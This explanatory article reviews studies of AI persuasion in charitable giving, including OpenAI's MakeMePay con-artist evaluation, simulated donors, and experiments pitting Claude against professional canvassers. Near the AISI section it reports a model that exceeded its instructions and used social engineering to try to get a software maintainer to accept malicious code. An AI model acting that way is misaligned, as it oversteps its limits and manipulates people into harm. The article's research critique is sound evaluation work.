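In the *GPT-4.5 system card*, OpenAI rated the model's persuasion risk as medium, the highest rating its scorecard then allowed for release. The company was already reconsidering its persuasion tests, because real-world influence also depends on how people personalise messages, spread them widely and repeat them over time.

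Seven weeks later, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) no longer listed persuasion as a tracked risk. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* also left it out of the "research categories", a second list for possible severe risks that don't yet meet the criteria for tracking. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected to leaving it off both lists and considered its inclusion one of the strengths of the first version. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe was more neutral, telling Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now see persuasion as an issue for society and regulators, or as something for its own usage rules to cover.

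It is unclear whether OpenAI still reports MakeMePay scores. Its 2025 framework doesn't require them, though its later governance framework lists harmful manipulation as a risk. The GPT-4.5 results are now mainly of historical interest, since OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* set 27 June 2026 as the date for removing that model from ChatGPT.

### The same test with different donors

Scores could depend on which model plays the mark. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, with GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5 nano as marks. Six models, from GPT-5 down to a small version of Meta's Llama, each played the con artist in 100 conversations with each mark.

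The researchers also told some of the marks how to change their beliefs in response to new information. They took the rules from psychology and economics, where researchers use them to describe how people depart from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability. One of these, Grether's model, is easiest to write with odds:

new odds = (old odds)^α × (strength of the evidence)^β

The strength of the evidence is how many times more likely that evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. The donor follows Bayes' rule when α and β are both 1. A β above 1 makes the donor overreact to evidence, and an α below 1 makes it give too little weight to what it believed before.

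For example, suppose a donor thinks there is a 50% chance that a cause is genuine, then reads something three times as likely to be written about a genuine cause as about a fake one. The rules lead to quite different beliefs:

| Rule | What the donor does | New belief |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | Gives the evidence its proper weight | 75% |
| Affine distortion | Moves only part of the way to the Bayesian answer, here half | 62.5% |
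| Motivated updating | Weighs the Bayesian answer against a wish to keep the old belief | Between 50% and 75% |
| Grether's model, with α = 1 and β = 2 | Overreacts to the evidence | 90% |

The larger models did well as con artists, both with Bayesian marks and with a mixture of all four kinds. But the mean donation varied substantially with the rule the mark followed. Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model, posed little risk to Bayesian marks but often succeeded with the others, especially those that followed Grether's model. GPT-5 and GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, were effective with every kind.

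A developer who tested Claude Sonnet 4 only on Bayesian marks could therefore have concluded that it was nearly harmless. OpenAI's original mark follows no formula, but it is told to be rational, which may have a similar effect. Averaging results over a mix of marks can also hide that a model is dangerous to some of them.

Even a "Bayesian" mark can be gullible. In one conversation that Cheng and colleagues print, the con artist makes a series of impressive claims about a charity, with no proof. The mark treats them as credible evidence, calculates that a gift is worth more to it than the money, and agrees to $20 and then to $30. It applied Bayes' rule but relied on the con artist for the strength of the evidence. A careful person would ask how likely a swindler is to make the same claims, because if a swindler is just as likely to make them as an honest fundraiser, Bayes' rule gives no reason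 to change one's belief.

The choice of simulated persuadee also affects training. In a separate game based on old court cases, Cheng and colleagues trained small models to argue for a conviction. Training against several kinds of simulated judge, rather than only Bayesian ones, increased the average change in the judges' beliefs by 2.5% to 12%. A model trained against one kind of listener apparently learns some habits that work less well on others.

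### Chatbots that practise on simulated persuadees

Researchers who study dialogue planning also use simulated donors, often with the 2019 PersuasionForGood corpus. In their systems, a planner chooses the chatbot's next move and a language model puts it into words. Training and testing a planner takes many conversations, so a second language model usually plays the donor.

*Simulation-Free Hierarchical Latent Policy Planning for Proactive Dialogues* (He, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes a planner called LDPP. It finds recurring moves in recorded conversations and learns which ones tend to work, instead of using a fixed list of strategies. The researchers trained it on 817 conversations from the corpus, plus others they generated with ChatGPT, and kept 100 for the test.

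In the test, one model tried to persuade another to donate. After each turn, ChatGPT classified the state of the conversation ten times, each time as reject (scored −1), neutral (−0.5), positive (0.1) or donate (1). A conversation succeeded if the average score rose above 0.6 within ten turns, and the success rate is the share of conversations that succeeded.

So success means that ChatGPT classified the persuadee as having agreed to donate. If six of the ten labels are "donate" and the rest are "positive", the average is 0.64 and the conversation counts as a success. If only five are "donate", the average is 0.55 and it doesn't count. He and colleagues chose this threshold to make the results more robust. The threshold used for an earlier planner, PPDPP, was 0.1, which one "donate" and nine "positive" labels would pass. A published success rate can therefore depend heavily on the threshold,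 which few readers will notice.

| Persuader | Success rate |
|---|---|
| LDPP, with a small Qwen model | 79.5% |
| PPDPP, with the same model | 74.5% |
| The same model without a planner | 63% |
| ChatGPT without a planner | 46% |

These figures aren't comparable with the 54% donation rate in the 2019 corpus, because a simulated persuadee makes no private decision after the chat and has no money to lose. The five-point gap between the two planners may also be due to chance, since its margin of error is about eight points if the researchers ran the 100 test conversations twice.

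He and colleagues criticise simulated users. They argue that ChatGPT's toneless style doesn't match the variety of real people, and that constant calls to it make training slow and expensive. LDPP trains on recorded conversations instead, although some of those came from ChatGPT. But the test still used a simulated persuadee, so the same criticism applies to the 79.5%.

The researchers also had three people compare conversations from the two planners, using a sample of 50. They preferred LDPP overall in 48% of cases and PPDPP in 22%. This is some evidence that LDPP's better score reflects better conversations, but the judges only read the chats and were not asked for money themselves.

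### When people and simulations get the same message

Testing whether a simulated persuadee can replace a person requires trying the same persuasion on both. *AI persuading AI vs AI persuading Humans* (Doudkin, Pataranutaporn and Maes, 2025) does this with messages about climate change and plastic waste.

The researchers recruited about 1,200 American adults and analysed the answers of 1,129. They made a simulated copy of each of these people, using a language model with that person's traits and background. They also invented 1,200 synthetic participants, with made-up names, jobs, hobbies and views on the climate. All participants, real and simulated, answered a questionnaire, then either read a fixed text or had a five-round conversation with a chatbot, and answered the questions again.

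The real people's answers hardly changed, whereas those of the other two groups often changed a lot. The figures below are average changes, converted to a scale of 0 to 100:

| Outcome | Real people | Simulated copies | Synthetic participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for climate policies | +1.4 | +5.0 | +10.1 |
| Intention to act | +0.7 | +10.7 | +18.7 |
| Sustainable consumption | +1.7 | +13.9 | +24.6 |
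| Reported use of single-use plastic | +0.1 | −20.9 | −16.6 |

The last row is the most informative, because a short chat can't change how much plastic someone has already used. The real people's answers stayed the same, but the plastic use reported by the language models was much lower after the chat. Doudkin and colleagues suspect a bias towards socially desirable answers. A simulated donor with the same bias would be very generous, since giving to charity is also socially desirable.

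The copies of real people were closer to human behaviour than the synthetic participants on most of these outcomes, so realistic personal details help, but the copies were still far off. On intention to act, they changed about 16 times as much as the people they represented.

A simulation that exaggerates every effect by the same factor can still rank messages correctly, but Doudkin and colleagues found no sign that the simulated rankings matched those from people. For reported behaviour, the messages that changed synthetic participants most tended to change people least, with a correlation of −0.97. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because it compares only four persuasion strategies and people barely responded to any of them. The order among people was therefore probably mostly noise, which no simulation could have predicted.

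The study also shows a risk of using simulations to choose what to test. Doudkin and colleagues first tried seven strategies on 15,000 synthetic participants and kept the four that seemed to work best. Almost none of the four had a detectable effect on real people. The discarded strategies might have done no better, but the simulation greatly overestimated the effect of a short chat.

The study shows that a language model can seem easy to persuade in a situation where people are not. It doesn't give a correction factor for MakeMePay, because it measured answers to survey questions rather than donations, and views about the climate may be harder to change than a decision about a small bonus.

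Simulations may improve if researchers fit them to records of what people did. Cheng and colleagues tried this with verdicts from the Old Bailey, London's historic criminal court. They estimated how strongly each court session had responded to evidence, then gave those numbers to language models playing the judge. Claude Sonnet 4 matched 80% of the real verdicts with the numbers and 71% with only a description of the judge's character. However, the researchers had estimated the numbers from the same sessions' verdicts, so the 80% doesn't measure how well the method predicts new decisions. Two smaller Llama models did slightly worse with the numbers than with the description.

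### What the scores are good for

Critics of MakeMePay object that nobody has shown that its scores predict how well a model manipulates people. OpenAI says openly that both parties are models, but a word like "manipulation" encourages people to read the results more broadly. Some news coverage treated the scores as evidence that OpenAI's o1 was about 20% more manipulative than GPT-4o, without limiting the claim to a game between chatbots.

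To answer the objection, researchers would need to test the same models on people and on the simulated mark, then see whether the two rankings match. Money Talks couldn't provide the human ranking because its margins of error were too wide to order the four models it tested. The comparison would need larger groups of people and models that differ clearly in persuasiveness.

Even without that check, MakeMePay has practical advantages. A developer can rerun it overnight on every version of a model, with the same mark and the same instructions. At 1,000 conversations per version, a difference of about five percentage points in the payment rate is unlikely to be due to chance. A similar test on 2,000 people would cost about £4,000 in pay alone, assuming ten minutes each at £12 an hour, and would take much longer to organise. The simulated test can also include fraud, since nobody can lose real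 money.

This makes MakeMePay useful for detecting changes between versions of a model. If a new version collects three times as much as the last one, something about the model has changed, and the developer has a good reason to run a test with people. A low score is weak evidence that a model is unpersuasive. The model may have refused to play a con artist, which a user might get around with a different prompt, or it may use methods that work on people but not on GPT-4o. The developer also has to keep GPT-4o as the mark, since replacing it with a newer model would change the scores even if the con artist stayed the same.

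## AI against professional fundraisers

None of the earlier tests had a modern language model and skilled human fundraisers ask the same group of people for money. Money Talks had no human persuaders, MakeMePay had no human donors, and the 2019 corpus has no control group. Hackenburg and colleagues filled these gaps in the last of four experiments, finished in May 2026. An AI and a team of professional canvassers asked people for real donations to Save the Children. The AI did much better, although the figure in the paper's summary, "more than 3x more effective", is easy to misread.

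### The canvassers and the model

The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a British fundraising firm. The researchers chose Save the Children as the charity because AppcoUK's team had experience raising money for it. From 2016 to 2023, the team collected £824,297 from 22,583 donors, an average of about £36.50 each. The canvassers in the previous experiment, also professionals from a UK firm, had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

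The canvassers earned £140 an hour, with prizes of £1,000, £750, £500 and £250 for the four best performers. They had a week's notice but no paid preparation and no practice in the chat format. At the median length of ten minutes, a conversation cost about £23 in wages and could raise at most £1. A charity would lose money this way, but the researchers were paying for a strong human baseline, and the canvassers had a much stronger financial incentive than the crowd workers of 2019.

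The AI was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which Hackenburg and colleagues picked because it had been the most consistently persuasive model in their earlier experiments. They told it to use a single strategy, giving concrete facts about what individual donations achieve. This strategy had worked well in the petition experiments. An ordinary chatbot with a vague instruction to raise money might therefore do worse.

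### Assignment and analysis

The persuadees came from Prolific, and the software randomly assigned them during the four hours a day when the canvassers were online. In the final data, 1,528 people had talked with the AI, 1,019 with a canvasser and 341 with an AI about a neutral topic. Each person took part only once, so a habitual donor couldn't be counted more than once, which was possible in the 2019 corpus.

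Only 3.5% of the people matched with a partner left before deciding on a gift, and the rate did not differ significantly between the groups. Selective dropout therefore can't explain much of the result.

Nobody told the persuadees whether their partner was human, but many could probably guess. In the first of the four experiments, the AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in less than a second. Research on labels conflicts, so it is unclear whether such guesses raised or lowered donations.

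Hackenburg and colleagues estimated the effects with a regression that predicts the percentage of the bonus each person gave. It compares the three groups after adjusting for age, political ideology, and how much people supported the charity and were willing to donate before the chat. Random assignment already makes the groups similar, so the adjustment mainly removes noise. The regression also accounts for some canvassers being better than others. Conversations with the same canvasser tend to have similar results, so a thousand conversations with 18 canvassers provide less information than a thousand with different canvassers.

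### How much more people gave

People who talked with the AI gave 21.3 percentage points more of their £1 bonus than the control group, which had a neutral chat. People who talked with the canvassers gave 6.6 points more than the control group. From every 1,000 people, the AI would raise about £213 more than the neutral chat, and the canvassers would raise about £66 more.

The gap between the AI and the canvassers was 14.7 points (95% confidence interval 11.3 to 18.1). This is the most reliable of the three figures because it compares the two large groups and doesn't use the smaller control group of 341 people.

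The share of people who gave anything was 6.0 percentage points higher with the AI than with the canvassers (2.6 to 9.5), and the average gift among givers was 12.9p higher (10.0p to 15.8p).

Hackenburg and colleagues put the raw donation rates in the paper's supplement, but the differences already say something about them. The gap in money per person is the sum of two parts:

gap = (canvassers' donation rate × 12.9p) + (0.06 × AI's mean gift among givers)

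The first part comes from larger gifts by people who would give to either persuader, and the second comes from gifts by the additional donors. Nobody could give more than £1, so the second part is at most 6p. The first part must then be at least 8.7p of the 14.7p, which requires a donation rate of at least 67% for the canvassers (8.7 ÷ 12.9). This bound is rough because all of the estimates are adjusted and have margins of error.

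For illustration, these invented figures fit the published differences:

| Persuader | Donation probability | Mean gift among givers | Mean gift per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canvassers | 80% | 60p | 48p |
| AI | 86% | 73p | 63p |

In this example, about 10p of the gap comes from larger gifts and 4p from additional donors, so the AI would mainly have persuaded willing people to give more. It would have had little room to add donors, since only a fifth of people gave the canvassers nothing.

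### What "more than 3x" means

The figure is a ratio of persuasive effects: 21.3 divided by 6.6 is 3.2. It does not mean that three times as many people gave or that the charity received three times as much money. In the illustration above, the AI has 1.08 times as many donors as the canvassers and raises 1.3 times as much money. Taken at face value, the published differences imply that the ratio of money raised is between about 1.25 and 1.5.

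Both ratios are valid. The larger one is relevant to a charity that already asks everyone for a donation if it wants to know what a persuader adds to that, while a charity that wants to forecast its income needs the smaller one.

The larger ratio is also much less certain than the gap, because its denominator is small. The confidence interval for the canvassers' effect runs from 1.5 to 11.6 points. Much of that uncertainty comes from the small control group, and it shifts both persuaders' estimates together without changing the gap between them. Keeping the gap at 14.7 points and moving the canvassers' effect to either end of its interval gives very different ratios:

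| Canvassers' effect | AI's effect | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 points | 16.2 points | 10.8 |
| 6.6 points | 21.3 points | 3.2 |
| 11.6 points | 26.3 points | 2.3 |

So the data are consistent with the AI being a little over twice as effective as the canvassers, but also with it being ten times as effective because the canvassers had almost no effect. A larger control group would have narrowed this range considerably.

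The first version of the paper, from June 2026, described the AI as nearly three times as effective as the canvassers. It estimated effects of 17.2 points for the AI and 6.4 for the canvassers, a ratio of 2.7. The November version raised the AI's estimate by about four points and hardly changed the canvassers', so the ratio rose above three and "nearly" became "more than". The differences in the donation rate and in the average gift among givers are the same in both versions. The change in the ratio is small compared with the uncertainty in either version's ratio.

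### The same contest over opinions

The other three experiments measured attitudes. Persuadees rated a policy position from 0 to 100, such as keeping the monarchy or raising the pension age, before and after a chat with a human or one of several AI models. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited increasingly capable human persuaders, starting with ordinary Prolific workers, then roughly the top tenth of 1,154 workers in a persuasion tournament, and then elite debaters. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research and earned a bonus for each conversation based on how they did relative to the AI. Later, 43 of the debaters returned after practising against the AI and seeing what it would have written at any point in their old conversations.

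| Human persuaders | Number | Change in attitude compared with control | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Prolific workers | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Best workers from the tournament | 87 | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

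The AI was more persuasive than every group of humans. Of the people who initially opposed a position, 48% supported it after talking with the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with humans. In the first two experiments, no individual human persuader had an estimated effect above the AI's average, before or after coaching.

Practised amateurs might have been an equally hard baseline to beat in the donation experiment. The table shows that in text chats about policy, the canvassers did no better than the best workers from the tournament, who had no professional training. The canvassers may have had more of an advantage in fundraising for a familiar charity, which is closer to their own work, but years of experience on the street don't guarantee skill at persuading people by text.

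### Holding the AI to human speed

The debaters averaged about 54 words and 95 seconds per message. To test whether the AI won because it wrote so much so quickly, Hackenburg and colleagues added a version of the AI that averaged about 51 words and 92 seconds per message.

The delay was easy to impose, but the models followed instructions about length only loosely. The researchers therefore changed the requested length every day to correct for earlier messages:

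new target = (desired average − share collected × average so far) ÷ (1 − share collected)

Suppose the desired average is 50 words, and the first 40% of the conversations averaged 56. The new target is (50 − 0.4 × 56) ÷ 0.6, or 46 words. If the model meets that target in the remaining conversations, the overall average will be 50.

Under these limits, the AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with a difference of 0.0 points (interval −1.7 to 1.6). The unrestricted AI in the same experiment was 4.2 points more persuasive than the restricted one. People talked with both versions for about the same number of turns, so shorter conversations don't explain why the restricted version lost its lead.

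Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI's advantage came largely from the amount of information it gave. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, against about 12 for the restricted version, and the number of claims correlated closely with the change in attitudes across all groups of persuaders. Persuadees also rated the restricted AI much lower for the strength of its arguments and how much they had learned. Its ratings for being enjoyable and understanding fell by only about half as much.

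Yet the number of claims can't be the whole explanation. Coaching led the debaters to make about 1.6 more claims per conversation, a 54% increase, which implies a total of only four or five. The restricted AI made more than twice as many claims as the coached debaters but only tied with them. The amount of text is more consistent with the tie. Multiplying average message length by the number of turns gives roughly 290 words per conversation for the coached debaters and 330 for the restricted AI, compared with about 1,900 for the unrestricted one. Perhaps a long, immediate reply impresses people partly because of its length, or debaters use each fact more persuasively.

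The experiment can't separate the effect of speed from that of length either, because the researchers restricted both together. The information also need not be true. In these experiments, some models were more accurate than the human persuaders, but others were far less accurate.

### Does the explanation apply to giving?

The donation experiment did not test a version of Claude with limits on its speed and message length, so it is unknown whether Claude would still have raised more money than the canvassers under those limits. There are reasons to expect that it would have lost at least some of its lead. Claude was instructed to supply facts about what gifts achieve, and 50-word messages leave little room for them. The canvassers also had to type under time pressure, which was not how they usually worked.

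Persuading someone to act may work differently from changing their opinion. In the petition experiments, conversations packed with information were less effective at getting people to act, and effects on attitudes did not predict effects on behaviour. The researchers therefore gave Claude a different strategy for the donation experiment from the information-heavy one used in the attitude experiments.

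The persuadees' ratings of their partners don't resolve this. Hackenburg and colleagues asked them two questions about each of seven strategies that might lead someone to give, and the AI scored higher than the canvassers on all 14. The differences were largest for helping people plan how they would act (15.0 points), building up from small commitments to larger ones (12.6 points), and giving information about what a gift achieves (10.3 points). The last was the only strategy that Claude had been told to use.

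The scores for the different techniques all moved in the same direction, possibly because Claude used many techniques without being asked. A halo effect could produce the same pattern. People who enjoy a conversation may rate everything about it highly, including techniques their partner never used, and people in this experiment did find the AI more enjoyable and more empathetic. People who have just decided to be generous may also look back more kindly on whoever asked them. The scores therefore can't show which technique brought in the money.

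A direct test would assign some participants to a version of Claude limited to human writing speed and message length, with the same instructions and the same £1. If it still raised about 15p more per person than the canvassers, what it wrote would have to explain the difference. If the gap disappeared, a charity could conclude that helping its canvassers write faster would be more useful than giving them better arguments.

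### Four and a half months later

About four and a half months after the first conversation, Hackenburg and colleagues offered participants another £1 and again let them give away any part of it. They detected no difference in giving between the groups.

This hardly matters for a single donation, since Save the Children already has the money, but it would matter a great deal for a monthly gift, which the donor can cancel at any time. The AI seems to have affected people's decision right after the chat, and there is no sign that it made them more generous in general.

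The follow-up can't rule out a small lasting effect. The original gap was nearly 15p, and a remaining difference of two or three pence would be hard to detect even if everyone had come back. Two opposite effects might also have cancelled out, if some people felt warmer towards the charity while others felt they had already done their part. People who had given more under the AI's influence did not become noticeably less generous afterwards, as they might have if they had felt tricked.

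### From a paid chat to a real campaign

The experiment took place in text, whereas canvassers usually meet people in person, where they can smile and are awkward to refuse. Hackenburg and colleagues reply that text is already an important medium, because political campaigns send billions of messages and some let volunteers hold two-way conversations with voters. They also cite research in which video was only slightly more persuasive than text. However, that research is about political messages, and watching a politician on a screen involves none of the social pressure of facing a fundraiser in person. The experiment is better evidence about fundraising by chat than about whether a chatbot could replace street fundraisers.

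The canvassers' work was harder than ordinary fundraising by chat because the rules barred them from pasting text. A professional who raised money this way every day would keep a file of good answers and reuse them. The ban presumably kept the canvassers from copying replies from a chatbot, which would have ruined the comparison. But it also removed the easiest way for them to write faster, and the AI's lead on attitudes came from writing faster and at greater length.

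The small stakes could have affected the result in either direction. Giving up part of an unexpected £1 is easy, which helps any persuader. But a canvasser could raise at most £1 from a conversation, while AppcoUK's real donors had given an average of £36.50. The test therefore couldn't measure skills that matter for larger gifts, such as earning enough trust for someone to hand over bank details.

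The persuadees' attention is probably the hardest condition for a charity to reproduce. They were paid about £12 an hour to talk to a stranger, whereas charities usually struggle to get people to open a message or stop on the street.

Felix Simon, an Oxford academic who studies the social effects of AI, accepts in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (2026) that chatbots can beat seasoned campaigners in an experiment. His central argument is that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them. He cites an estimate that AI costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaign methods. That saving is modest, given that AI can write almost for free.

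The same arithmetic applies to donations. Suppose five out of every 100 people will stop for a canvasser but only one will chat with a fundraising bot, and the effects per conversation are the same as in the experiment. The canvasser then raises an extra 33p per 100 people approached (5 × 6.6p), and the bot about 21p. The bot raises less because it has a fifth as many conversations, even though each one brings in about three times as much extra money. It could still raise more in total by contacting far more people, since it can hold thousands of conversations at once and doesn't cost £140 an hour.

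Hackenburg and colleagues largely agree about reach, writing that for mass persuasion, the number of people exposed to a message can matter more than how persuasive it is, and that sustained conversations like theirs are hard to get outside a paid survey. They also ask what AI persuasion would replace. A charity gains 14.7p per conversation if a bot replaces a canvasser, but 21.3p if nobody would otherwise have asked the person to donate.

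Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that if every campaign and intelligence agency had access to superhuman persuasion, its effects should be visible by now, and that they are not. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, Linch (2026) doubts that the advantage extends outside the lab, and counts attracting attention and building relationships as part of persuasion. The canvasser experiment tested neither of these skills, because the researchers supplied the audience and each pair met only once. But the lack of visible effects is weak evidence about fundraising in particular, because charities may be using chatbots successfully without publishing the results, or may never have tried them.

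The difficulty of getting someone's attention also offers less protection when their job requires them to read what strangers send. AISI's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026), a summary of research by the British institute that funded the experiment, reports that during one of the institute's own security tests in the summer, a model went beyond its instructions and used social engineering to try to get the maintainer of an open-source software project to accept malicious code. Maintainers routinely review contributions from people they have never met, whereas the experiment paid participants £12 an hour to listen.

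## Written appeals and donation advice

The fundraisers and Claude talked with people live, and both were trying to raise money. Two other projects from 2026 each dropped one of these conditions. In one, people and a language model wrote short appeals that readers couldn't answer, and the model's appeals raised slightly more money. In the other, people and a model discussed a donation with participants but only gave advice. Participants found the model's advice much more convincing than a person's, but it made no detectable difference to what they gave.

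### Ten cents and six charities

*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) reports two experiments on written appeals. American participants saw six posts on one page, formatted like Twitter/X. Each post asked for donations to a different cancer research charity in no more than 280 characters. The charities were real but hadn't written the posts. Participants could divide a 10-cent bonus between themselves and the six charities however they liked.

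Each participant saw six posts. GPT-4.5, the model OpenAI had tested with MakeMePay, wrote three, and people wrote the other three. The posts didn't show who had written them. In each set of three, one post was generic, one addressed people of the participant's age group, sex, politics and religiosity, and one addressed people with a contrasting profile. For example, an older, religious, right-leaning man also saw posts aimed at young, non-religious, left-leaning women. The researchers varied which charity went with which kind of post so that a charity's popularity wouldn't give either author an advantage.

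| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 658 | 642 |
| Human writers | 16 graduate students trained in behavioural science | 164 Prolific workers |
| Participants who gave anything | 90% | 77% |
| Average share of the bonus per post by the model | 14.2% | 13.3% |
| Average share of the bonus per post by a person | 12.7% | 10.5% |
| Average part of a donor's gifts that went to the model's posts | 52.7% | 55.3% |

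The gaps between the model's posts and the human ones are small. With three posts by each author, the model's posts collected about 4.3 cents per person in the first experiment and the human posts 3.8 cents. In the second, the amounts were 4.0 and 3.2 cents. Neither gap is likely to be due to chance (p = 0.014 and 0.004). But each of the 1,300 participants had only ten cents to give away, and few people will think hard about such a small amount.

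### The human writers

The 16 students wrote about 300 posts, or 19 each, for 24 combinations of age, sex, politics and religiosity, most of which didn't describe them. They had the same instructions as the model and could look things up online, but couldn't use AI.

In the second experiment, Caffier and colleagues tried to give human writers a better chance. They recruited writers from the same population as the participants and had them write personalised posts only for people like themselves. The writers of the ten most effective posts each won $10. The researchers reused the model's posts from the first experiment, so only the human posts were new.

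The better incentives didn't visibly help. The model's share of the donations was 10.6 percentage points higher than the Prolific workers' and 5.3 points higher than the students'. Caffier and colleagues suggest that the students may have been better writers. That is plausible, but the difference between the two leads has a margin of error of about 7.5 points, so it could easily be due to chance.

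Neither group wrote appeals for a living, and the researchers name professional fundraising copywriters as the next comparison to make. Their main analysis accounts for differences between participants and between charities, but not between writers. If a few of the 16 students were dull writers, dozens of posts would be dull, so the first result is probably less certain than its p-value suggests.

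The students' posts were slightly longer than the model's (39 words on average, against 36), so length can't explain the model's lead. In the experiments on opinions, by contrast, the AI lost its lead over coached debaters once it had to write at human length and speed. The model's posts used longer words, a more varied vocabulary, and more positive and moral language than the human posts, and were harder to read by a standard formula. Nobody varied these features separately, so it isn't clear which of them helped, if any.

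### A larger slice of the same money

In the fundraiser experiment, a persuader had to overcome the other person's wish to keep the money. Here, each post also competed with five others, so a larger gift doesn't mean the same thing in both experiments.

Someone who always gives away 8 of their 10 cents would give 4 cents to the charities with human-written posts and 4 to those with model-written posts if the posts were equally good. If the model's posts were better, the split might be 3 and 5. The charities with model-written posts would then receive 2 cents more than the others, but the total would still be 8 cents. If all six charities switched to the model, each might receive the same amount as when the posts were equally good.

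Something like this may have happened in the experiments. Every participant saw both the model's posts and human ones, so the experiments don't show what people give when they see only one kind. The results suggest that a model might help a charity compete for attention and money, but they aren't evidence that the model made anyone more generous.

The design makes small differences easier to detect. Someone who gives away the whole bonus whatever they read would provide no useful data in a test of whether people give or keep the money, but they can still favour some posts over others. Because each participant judged both authors, a generous person adds to both totals. However, participants could compare the posts side by side. In a real feed, they would see one appeal among unrelated posts, and a slightly better sentence might make no difference.

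Participants in an earlier experiment could not keep any of the money. White, Allen and colleagues (2025), in *Increasing effective charitable giving with personalized LLM conversations*, had 1,952 people divide $1 between their favourite charity and the Against Malaria Foundation, which charity raters consider one of the most effective in the world. A personalised conversation with a language model increased donations to the foundation by 46.6%, compared with a conversation on an unrelated topic. A fixed message written by a model increased them by 28.7%. Another version of the paper, *Increasing the effectiveness of charitable giving with AI-generated persuasion*, reports a 45.9% increase from the conversation.

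Every extra cent for the foundation came from the favourite charity's share, so these percentages measure how far people redirected their giving. A 46.6% increase could mean a rise from 20 cents to about 29. Like Money Talks, the experiment had no human persuaders.

### What personalisation added

White and colleagues compared a personalised conversation with a fixed text, so their results can't show how much of the effect came from personalisation. Caffier and colleagues varied personalisation separately and got mixed results.

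In the first experiment, personalised posts raised no more than generic ones. In the second, personalised posts raised 13.7% of the bonus per post, compared with 11.1% for generic posts and 11.0% for posts aimed at the wrong kind of person. The advantage over generic posts is statistically significant (p = 0.010).

Caffier and colleagues think personalisation worked better in the second experiment because people were writing for their own group. But the model's personalised posts also did better against its generic ones in that experiment (p = 0.059, compared with 0.77 in the first), even though its posts hadn't changed. The human posts showed a similar pattern (p = 0.15, compared with 0.89). None of these four differences is statistically significant, and chance differences between the two groups of participants are at least as good an explanation.

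### Advice about a £97 prize

Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, kept the live chat but did not aim to raise money. They entered participants in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize each would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Before deciding, some participants discussed the choice with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some not at all. The researchers promised to carry out the winner's decision.

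The final sample of 572 people included about 150 who acted as advisors. The statistical tests imply that 423 people decided on a gift.

| Advisor | Mean gift | 95% interval | Share of the £97 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.5 | £25.8 | £21.9 to £29.7 | 27% |
| Another participant | £28.3 | £24.5 to £32.2 | 29% |
| Nobody | £30.4 | £26.2 to £34.5 | 31% |

None of the differences is significant, and people with no advisor gave the most. A few people can move these averages. Two participants cut their planned gifts by £96 and £73 after talking to the model, which lowered their group's mean by about £1.17.

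A lottery lets researchers ask about a large sum at little expense, but a participant who promises £30 pays only if they win. Promising £30 therefore costs less than handing it over, but more than answering a hypothetical question.

### How strong is the evidence for no difference?

Maier and colleagues used Bayes factors to judge whether there was really no difference or the experiment was just too small to detect one. As Pawel, Heyard and colleagues (2024), in *Replication of null results*, explain, a Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predict the data:

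Bayes factor = probability of the data if there is no difference ÷ probability of the data if there is one

A factor of 5 means that the data are five times as probable if there is no difference. By convention, a factor of 3 counts as substantial evidence and 10 as strong. It can also update a prior belief. Someone who starts out thinking that "no difference" and "some difference" are equally likely would end up with the probabilities in the last column:

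| Comparison | Difference in mean gift | Bayes factor | Probability of no difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model against nobody | −£4.6 ± £5.7 | 2.37 | 70% |
| Model against person | −£2.5 ± £5.5 | 5.21 | 84% |
| Person against nobody | −£2.1 ± £5.7 | 5.92 | 86% |

None of the three reaches 10, and the comparison between the model and no advice doesn't reach 3.

The Bayes factors also depend on how large a difference one expects if there is one. Maier and colleagues used a standard setting, which assumes that the difference is equally likely to be above or below about 0.7 standard deviations. Gifts in this experiment had a standard deviation of roughly £24, so the midpoint is about £17, which is a lot to expect from a four-minute chat. If one expects differences of a few pounds instead (a normal distribution with a standard deviation of £4), the three factors fall to between roughly 0.7 and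 1.4, which is hardly any evidence either way.

The experiment therefore provides good evidence against large effects but little evidence about small ones. The range for the effect of the model's advice, compared with no advice, runs from about £10 less to £1 more. An increase of £1 is about 1% of the prize, whereas Claude's fundraising raised gifts by 21% of the bonus. But if the model's advice had reduced gifts by a fifth, an experiment of this size would have had only slightly better than an even chance of detecting the reduction.

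### An advisor isn't a fundraiser

ChatGPT's instructions explained the lottery, told it that a user would ask for advice, and asked it to stay on topic. They didn't tell it to raise money. The human advisors had similar instructions and no reward for a larger gift.

The model affirmed the participant's plan in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisors. It never openly challenged the plan, so it gave participants little reason to change it. The provisional amount participants named before the chat accounted for about 69% of the variation in their final gifts.

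When the model suggested an amount, the average was £36.7, almost the same as the human advisors' £35.9. But when the researchers asked the model to make the decision itself, outside a conversation, it gave the entire £97 to charity in all 20 attempts, so one can't predict a model's advice from what it would do with the money.

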